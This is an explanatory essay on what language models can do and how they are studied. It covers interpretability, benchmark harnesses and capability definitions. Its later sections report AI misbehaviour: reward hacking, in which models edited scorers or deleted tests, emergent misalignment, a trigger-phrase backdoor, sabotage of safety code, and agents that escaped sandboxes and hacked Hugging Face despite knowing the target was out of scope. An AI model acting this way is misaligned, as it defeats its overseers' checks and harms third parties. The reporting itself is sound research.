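Large language models learn to add from ordinary text, without training on a table of sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and found that they represent a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on a line that tracks its size. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Adding these positions gives 15, which wraps around to 5, the last digit of 95.

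To test this, researchers gave a model a sum and replaced its internal numbers for the first operand with values calculated from the circles and the line for a different operand. In GPT-J, one of the models, this moved the output towards the new answer 86% as much as copying in the real internal numbers did. For multiplying by 1.5, the figure was only 66%, so the circles and the line are only part of the explanation.

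Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have traced more varied behaviour in one of its commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), they built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, patterns like the one researchers found for cyclones in GraphCast. For a given prompt, they mapped which features increased or reduced which others, then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

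When Claude added 36 and 59, it did two calculations in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table of single-digit sums to find that the answer must end in 5, because 6 plus 9 does. Combining the two results gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately. Asking the model therefore doesn't reveal how it adds.

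The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. A volume's year is its number added to the year before the first volume, which ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5. The model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", it predicted 1998.

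### A rhyme chosen in advance

When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it appears to consider possible rhymes before starting the second line, even though its training objective scores one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

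Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and 70% of the lines then ended in that word. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they studied. In the rest, either the model did not plan or their method missed the planning.

The same study partly explains how a model translates without a translation program. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Most of the features for "small" and "opposite" were the same in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the question.

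### What the 2026 work adds

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal patterns in Claude, each corresponding to one word. The company calls this set the J-space and says it "wasn't designed or programmed by us". To find the patterns, researchers measured how a small change inside the network affects the chance of each word appearing later, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts.

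Researchers asked a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model's pattern for "spider" became active partway through the calculation, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in four prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed to match, so the model was using the same stored pattern in four different calculations.

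The researchers also removed the J-space's most active contents. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on multi-step problems fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that Claude uses these patterns to solve such problems, since erasing a mere record of results would not have lowered the score much.

Anthropic was studying its own product, however, and few outsiders can look inside Claude. The Hugging Face blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the technique more than Anthropic's wider conclusions. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the technique approximate and incomplete. The technique finds only concepts that a single token can express, and its output for roughly the first third of the network is mostly unreadable.

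Most of what language models do still has no such explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say they captured only a small part of the mechanism even in those cases. The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often can't say why a model fails or generalises unexpectedly. Some researchers are trying to automate the work. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had language models explain 84 small circuits. They found the models promising, but the main obstacle was checking reliably whether an explanation is right.

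### Does the model only recombine what people wrote?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still argue that everything the models did came from their data. On this view, a language model only stores and recombines what people have written. Briggs would add that the developers chose the data.

Some of what models do fits this description well. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books so thoroughly that researchers could reconstruct one from a single passage. For some books, the amount memorised was about ten times the researchers' worst-case estimate. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that memorisation has the strongest effect on factual questions, which is to be expected because facts such as the capital of Texas can't be worked out by reasoning. The effect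 is stronger in larger models.

Research on arithmetic also gives the sceptic some support. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons in four language models, including two of the three that Kantamneni and Tegmark later studied, and found a collection of shortcuts. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180. Others respond to different simple patterns in the numbers, and the neurons together favour 158. The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a pattern of this kind.

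Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single general method, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark think they add on circles. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 looks like a heuristic by itself, but it could also mark one point on the circle that repeats every 10. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, also mentions a finding of separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. The question is still open, but none of these accounts describes a model that looks up finished sums.

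The number of possible sums is also evidence against simple lookup. Nikankin and colleagues could test one of their models on about 500,000 additions in which every number, including the answer, is between 0 and 1,000. The 3,200 neurons are far too few to store a separate answer for each. A patchwork of shortcuts is cruder than the schoolbook method, but it still produces answers to sums the model may never have seen.

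The modular addition network is a harder case for the sceptic, because it never saw any human writing. It was trained on a list of sums with their answers, and it correctly answered thousands of pairs that were not on the list. For centuries people have known the trigonometric identities it uses, but the list contained no trigonometry. The sceptic can fairly say that the regularity was already in the sums, but a method for exploiting it is more than the sums themselves.

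In large models, recall and calculation can contribute to the same answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found both a direct association between Dallas and Austin and a two-step route through Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, so the model was combining facts it had memorised. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memory as the foundation of generalisation and cites analytical work in which a single network memorises facts and learns rules.

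How well "recombination" describes a model's output depends on how large the pieces are. A model that reproduces a novel is reusing whole passages. If the pieces can be as small as words, nearly every sentence that people write is also a recombination. When GPT-3 used an unfamiliar word after one definition, its training data certainly included examples of other words being defined and then used, but if the researchers had just invented the word, the data did not include the sentence GPT-3 wrote.

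Training data can be useful even if it isn't about anything. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes language models that trained on abstract, structured sequences before any ordinary text. This improved their later learning of language, code and mathematics. The sequences had no facts or phrases to recombine, so the benefit must have come from practice in handling structure.

### What the data made possible and what the programmer wrote

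A language model's abilities depend on its training data, but programmers do not write those abilities into its code. If developers removed all the French from the training text without changing the code, a model trained on the remaining text could not translate into French.

The people who wrote the French text were not programming either. Someone who posts a recipe in two languages helps make translation possible but does not write a rule for a computer to follow, and probably has no connection with the company that trains the model. The claim that an AI system does only what its code and operators determine leaves these people out. Developers are responsible for choosing the text, as Samuel was for choosing the games his checkers program learned from. But they can choose 300 billion tokens without knowing what procedures the model will learn from them.

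Developers also influence which procedures a model learns, sometimes with a very small piece of code. Nanda and colleagues added a penalty for large parameters, called weight decay. Without this penalty or something similar, their networks never learned to add pairs they hadn't seen in training. Memorising the training pairs takes larger parameters than the trigonometric method, so the penalty gradually pushed the networks towards trigonometry. The researchers wrote the penalty themselves, but they discovered the trigonometric method only when they analysed the trained network.

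## Are a system's capabilities fixed once training ends?

When training ends, developers usually freeze the parameters, so a language model can answer a million people without its parameters changing. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from an earlier conversation, it's normally because other software saved the name as text and added it to the model's input. Some systems do keep learning in use, as Samuel's checkers program did, but most deployed language models don't. People who call AI an appliance are right that using such a model doesn't change its parameters.

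Frozen parameters also fix how a model will respond to every possible input, including the vast majority that nobody has tried. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts. A model's developers may therefore still be discovering its abilities after training has fixed them.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he judges one vase correctly, he may have been lucky. If he fails in a badly lit room, he may still have the skill. And if he gets every vase right because he has already seen them all with their labels on, he has shown only that he remembers them.

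They propose a definition that deals with all three cases. In simplified form:

```
a model can do X if and only if:
    under some set of conditions,
    when its output is aimed at X, it reliably succeeds at X
```

The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking each word from the model's probabilities. Harding and Sharadin also call "aimed at X" trying, by which they mean that doing X explains the output better than anything else does, not that the model has a will. They suggest a way to check this. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question will fail this check, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. A model that has memorised the answers to a test will fail on new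 questions.

Because the definition requires only *some* set of conditions, reliable success under one set is enough to show that a model has an ability, while showing that it lacks one would require ruling out every set. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open problem how to prove that a model lacks a capability without testing it on every input. A related problem is how to tell a model that lacks an ability from one that has it but didn't use it. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the search for conditions that bring out an ability.

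Even the right prompt can't make a model do everything. A prompt that contains the answer doesn't show that the model has an ability, because the model is then copying. Many abilities will fail to appear under any conditions, though testers can only become more confident of that as they try more conditions.

The answer also depends on whether "the system" means the model or the whole product. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its parameters and architecture and treat everything around it as conditions it operates under. Suppose a model can write malicious software, and a company adds a filter that blocks every such program. The model can still write these programs even though the product as a whole can't supply them.

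### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test made of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, and the score compares a model's performance with theirs, including how many actions it needs. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another.

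The setups differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long histories so that the model can go on using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that influences how much the model works through before it answers:

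| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Someone who saw only the Standard run at low effort would have thought Astra was bad at these games. Extra spending doesn't explain the gap, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

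OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers were "puzzled" when Sol scored 7.8%, because the same model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar gap.

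To tell whether one model is better than another, testers have to use the same setup for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The comparable scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

The Provider Adapter supplied memory, and Astra did much worse without it. But the harness has no information about the games, so Astra can't have learned from it how they worked. Credit is harder to divide between the model and its software in a third setup, which let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and others to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Harding and Sharadin would probably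 agree, since they suggest treating a model with very complex software around it as a new model.

### What a larger budget buys

A language model produces its reasoning one token at a time, so a limit on tokens works like a time limit in an exam. An attempt that would reach the answer after 3 million tokens fails if the limit is 1 million but succeeds if it is 10 million.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much this matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five tests:

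| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

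The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a computing budget 600 times larger made almost no difference, so more computing does not always reveal more ability.

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 without it. Part of the larger gain therefore depended on information that a real user often can't provide. They also counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the success rate on most of the tests. Finding the right answer at some point is a weaker ability than choosing the right one to submit, and a larger budget can improve one more than the other.

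The Erdős problems, open questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, are a harder test. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so a model can't succeed by remembering a solution. It has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, each of which had one attempt per problem with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other four solved none.

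Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying setups, and the total rose to five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the original budget would have cut those attempts off. Chance also affects which problems get solved. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, three attempts will all fail about 30% of the time. Epoch AI made 172 attempts on the problems that Astra did not solve, but only two to five on most of them, so Astra may be able to solve a few of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports similar variation between runs for GPT-5 Pro, which solved six problems in each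 of two runs but eight different problems in total.

One success in three tries is hardly reliable, so it is doubtful that Astra "can" solve problem 571 by Harding and Sharadin's definition. But a proof that passes the checker only has to be found once. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by letting the required reliability depend on the task, and they note that even a single success may be a concern for some harmful abilities.

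Requiring proofs in Lean may also hide some of a model's ability. Epoch AI mentions an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model proved in 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find such an argument and still run out of money before finishing the formal version. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But those solutions are little evidence of what Astra can do, because many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI published that month.

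Sometimes a trained model has an ability that goes unnoticed because nobody has asked it to use it. A post on the blog thezvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, includes a claim that two models already on the market, Sol and Anthropic's Fable, could also prove one of Astra's results, the existence of nonsofic groups, when users asked them to in their ordinary chat interfaces. The claim is second-hand, and by then people knew that the statement was provable, which makes a proof easier to look for. If the claim is true, models that people were using every day already had the ability.

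### How light further training brings out an ability

Developers can also change the parameters slightly and see what capabilities appear. A small change can have a large effect. If the network from the previous section that learned to add modulo 113 were given one more possible answer, "don't know", with a score so high that the network always output it, the network would fail all 12,769 sums. But the trigonometry it uses to add would be intact, and training on ten sums could lower that single score and restore all the correct answers.

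A network can't learn the other 12,759 sums from just ten. The original network needed about 3,830 examples to learn its method, so anyone who saw the altered network recover after ten could infer that it already had the method. Harding and Sharadin make the same inference about language models. If developers can get a model to do something with very little extra training, compared with the training used to build it, that is indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. The evidence weakens as the extra training increases, because a model can learn something new with enough training.

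*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that further training of a neural network often left an earlier ability in place and added a "wrapper", a small piece of processing in the later part of the network that changed its output. When the researchers removed the wrapper, either directly or through more training, the network did well at its original task again.

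Harding and Sharadin think that training chatbots to refuse harmful requests works in much the same way, making a model less likely to attempt such a request but hardly changing how well it would do if it tried. They point out that this training changes the parameters relatively little, that a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and that users have found prompts that get around it. They also admit a problem with their definition. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to produce hate speech, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but under their definition it might still have it.

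### Can makers foresee what a model will be able to do?

Developers also want to predict what a model will be able to do before they spend months training it, and researchers have argued for years about whether they can.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tests, for instance, GPT-3's smaller versions scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply with size. A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models' answers.

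The arithmetic behind their reply is simple. Suppose an answer has five digits, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the digits are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵:

| Chance that each digit is right | Whole answer right, 5 digits | Whole answer right, 20 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% |
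| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the model goes from almost always wrong to mostly right on five-digit answers. On 20-digit answers, it is still almost always wrong at 0.8 and then improves very quickly. In real sums the digits aren't independent, because one missed carry can make several of them wrong, but the effect is similar. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the sudden gains became gradual.

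Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual progress, but that this can't be the whole explanation, since some jumps also occur on tests where the model only has to pick a category. Later researchers looked for a better measure than size. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) cites work that relates test scores to a model's pretraining loss. In one of the cited studies, Du and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks models do no better than guessing until the loss falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit, so some of the jumps seem to be real.

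*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is more encouraging for forecasters. It finds that, across many models, the best attainable score on most tasks follows a smooth S-shaped curve as pretraining computing power increases, and that this curve changes little over time. Mathematical reasoning is an exception, because better methods keep shifting its curve.

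Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a score can jump without a jump inside the model, but the jump in the score still matters in practice. An accountant needs all five digits to be correct, so the rise from 3% to 59% makes a real difference to the accountant, and a developer could have predicted it only by measuring accuracy on each digit all along. The curves also forecast scores only on existing tests and don't show which tests are missing.

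Experts also guess wrong about tests they designed themselves. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even in games both could finish. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra beat the typical human on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average.

### What OpenAI did not know about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model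 it had built but not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

After more than three weeks of further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did far better on these than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

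OpenAI reported these results itself, and a reputation for dangerous power can help sell a product. But the company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, which is expensive and makes it less likely that the claims were only advertising.

OpenAI foresaw this kind of ability, since it had described the threshold more than two years earlier. But it could not tell from the code it had written and the data it had chosen whether its new model, Astra, had crossed that threshold. Its staff had to test Astra on real software, much as an outsider would, though with better access.

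### The hammer's maker

Someone who thinks of AI as an appliance can reply that any tool has uses its maker didn't foresee. A hammer's maker doesn't foresee that somebody will use it to crack walnuts or prop open a window. The sociologist Davis (2022) makes the general point in *‘Affordances’ for Machine Learning* that a technology's features shape its uses without determining them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that unforeseen uses alone make AI special.

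The view that AI systems can do only what their code and operators determine confuses two statements that Harding and Sharadin keep apart, "the model can do this" and "a person can do this using the model". When a sculptor carves a face with a hammer and chisel, the skill is the sculptor's. A beginner could not carve the face with the same hammer, while the sculptor could do almost as well with a different one. Epoch AI's benchmark run roughly reversed this comparison by keeping the problems, instructions and budget the same and changing only the model. Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. The people running the test contributed no proofs, and no mathematician had a proof for either problem when they started.

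Users still contribute to the results. A good prompt or the right memory setting can triple a score, and a person has to think of the question about nonsofic groups. A user who breaks a problem into steps for a weak model may be supplying most of the ability. Researchers can test this by varying the user and the model separately and seeing which change affects the result.

An ability can also lie in the artefact when no AI is involved. A pocket calculator can divide 8,811 by 267 for someone who never learned long division, but an engineer wrote its division procedure and knew it was there. Medicines are a closer comparison to AI. Pfizer developed sildenafil, now famous as Viagra, as a heart drug and discovered its best-known effect in trials. That effect came from the drug, not from any skill of the patient's. The chemists knew the molecule's exact structure, but they still had to give it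 to people to find out what it did.

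## Do the operator's instructions settle what the system does?

Most language models can write a convincing scam email but rarely do. On the commanded reading, the operator's instructions determine which of its abilities a model uses. This is hard to defend for an agent, which in engineering use is a model that takes actions through software over many steps, such as opening files, running programs and reading the results. An operator may write half a page of instructions for several days of work, so something besides the instructions has to determine the rest of what the agent does.

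### From a wish to an action

Suppose a company wants an agent that repairs faulty programs. The developer who trains it needs a score, and no formula measures whether a program does what its users need. So the developer rewards the share of automatic tests that the repaired program passes. One training task is a function that should return the square of a number, and the tests try it with 2 and 3. Both of these versions pass:

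```
square(n):   return n × n

square(n):   if n is 2, return 4
             if n is 3, return 9
```

The second version is useless for any other number, but it earns the same reward. If the agent often writes such code in training, it develops a tendency to write code just to pass the tests. Later an operator tells it to make all the tests pass and lets it edit every file, including the tests, without noticing that two of the tests contradict each other. The agent can't satisfy that instruction with an honest repair, but it can do so by deleting one of the contradictory tests.

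| Step | Who or what settles it | How it can part from the wish |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The developer | The score measures a stand-in for what people want |
| Learned tendencies | Training | Several behaviours earn the same score |
| Instructions | The operator | They leave choices open, or ask for the stand-in |
| Permissions | The operator | They allow more than the task needs |
| Surroundings | Partly the operator, partly nobody | The task is impossible, or the system meets something unexpected |

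The operator's instructions are one of the five steps. Engineers who choose a reward for a refinery controller can also get the objective wrong, but their controller moves a couple of valves within fixed limits, so it can behave unexpectedly in fewer ways.

### A boat that never finished the race

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described the best-known early example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They used reinforcement learning to train a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the goal as finishing ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the program's average score was about 20% higher than that of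 human players.

In a made-up example where each target is worth 10 points, a racing boat that hits 30 targets in three minutes earns 300 points. A boat that hits three targets every 15 seconds earns 360 in the same time. The training procedure rewarded only points, so nothing in it favored racing.

Anyone who thinks of AI as an appliance can fairly call this a programming mistake. The developers rewarded the program for scoring points, which it did, and they could have written a better formula. The program also didn't ignore an instruction, since nothing in its input mentioned winning.

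This defence is weaker for language models, because the text they are given often states the user's intention. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes models that earned scores by unintended means, which engineers call reward hacking. The models altered the scoring code or looked up the answer the scorer used for comparison. OpenAI's o3 did such things in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks and in under 1% at a broader set. In the first set the models could read the scoring program, which probably accounts for part of the difference. Misunderstanding the request is a poor explanation for this behaviour, because when METR asked o3 afterwards whether this was what the user had intended, it answered no ten times out of ten.

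### What training on insecure code did

Training can also produce exactly the behaviour the developer's objective specifies, along with much that it doesn't specify. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported the clearest example in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without saying so. The examples contained no opinions or advice about anything except code.

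The team then asked the retrained model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. In some, it wrote that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers to the same questions. The researchers had chosen those eight because they brought out striking answers. On a wider set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

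| Further training | Harmful answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the assistant doesn't disclose | About 20% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| None | None |

The second row matters most because the assistant wrote the same kind of insecure code there, so the code alone can't be the cause. The exchanges differ in what they imply about the assistant, which deceives the user in one case and helps with a lesson in the other. Another control tested whether the training had only removed the model's tendency to refuse. A model trained to comply with harmful requests did so, whereas the insecure-code model still refused most of them and volunteered harmful answers to harmless questions.

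In another variant of the training data, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. The model trained on this data gave harmful answers about half the time when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

The team's later *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), reports the effect in several models, at rates of up to 50%.

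Researchers have since proposed two explanations that fit together quite well. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for features inside GPT-4o, much as others did in GraphCast. They found one that is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Raising it made the original model give harmful answers, and lowering it made the retrained model stop giving them. On this account, the model had already learned a pattern for villains in pretraining, and training on insecure code activated it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed the change.

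That leaves the question of why training changes a general pattern when a narrow one would do. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took it up in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, and a toy model shows the idea. Let g be the strength of a general harmful pattern and c the strength of one that affects only code:

```
harm in answers about code      = 3g + c
harm in answers about the rest  = 3g
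```

The 3 represents the assumption that pretraining has made the general pattern the more powerful of the two. Both numbers start at 0, and the training data sets a target of 10 for harm in code and no target for anything else. Gradient descent moves each number in proportion to its effect, so g moves three times as far as c, and training ends at g = 3 and c = 1. Harm in code is then 10, which meets the target, but harm in everything else has risen to 9. Setting g to 0 and c to 10 would also have met the target, but that solution is further from the starting point.

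Turner and colleagues used bad medical advice instead of insecure code. They managed to train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise any change in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the general solution, in which the model gave bad answers on other subjects too, fitted the data better than the narrow one for the same amount of change in the parameters.

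A commercial model is more likely to learn to cheat during training than to be deliberately trained on insecure code, and learning to cheat may have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of quite different behaviour, and in one of them it tried to sabotage safety-research code 12% of the time. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the decline on the other tests disappeared.

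### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a string of characters, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards its customers get, to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

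According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, some agents got out onto the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in an internal server. There they found login details that people had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they used these to break into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, did the rest.

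OpenAI let in three investigators from outside safety organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages on the internal server, and about 700 of those took part in the attack.

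The investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces for itself while it works. When they write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they are summarising that text and the actions that followed it. Such text can be inaccurate about what happens inside a model, as when Claude gave a false account of how it did addition, but here the agents' actions mostly match it.

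Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions clearly told the agents that only the specified flaw counted and that other approaches would fail. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve that way. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task, but they expected a scorer to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. An AI classifier found that 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour gave this as a reason, though the investigators had little time to check the classifier.

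The expectation was wrong, because OpenAI had never set up that check. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had, so the operator's actual scoring doesn't explain the attack either. The attack followed from what the agents inferred about the scoring after reading a paper on ExploitGym.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results might help the others. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and thinks this habit carried over to a channel it had not provided.

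Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The transcripts contradict this, at least for the agents whose reasoning the investigators sampled. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", which excluded Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it." A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. The investigators found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

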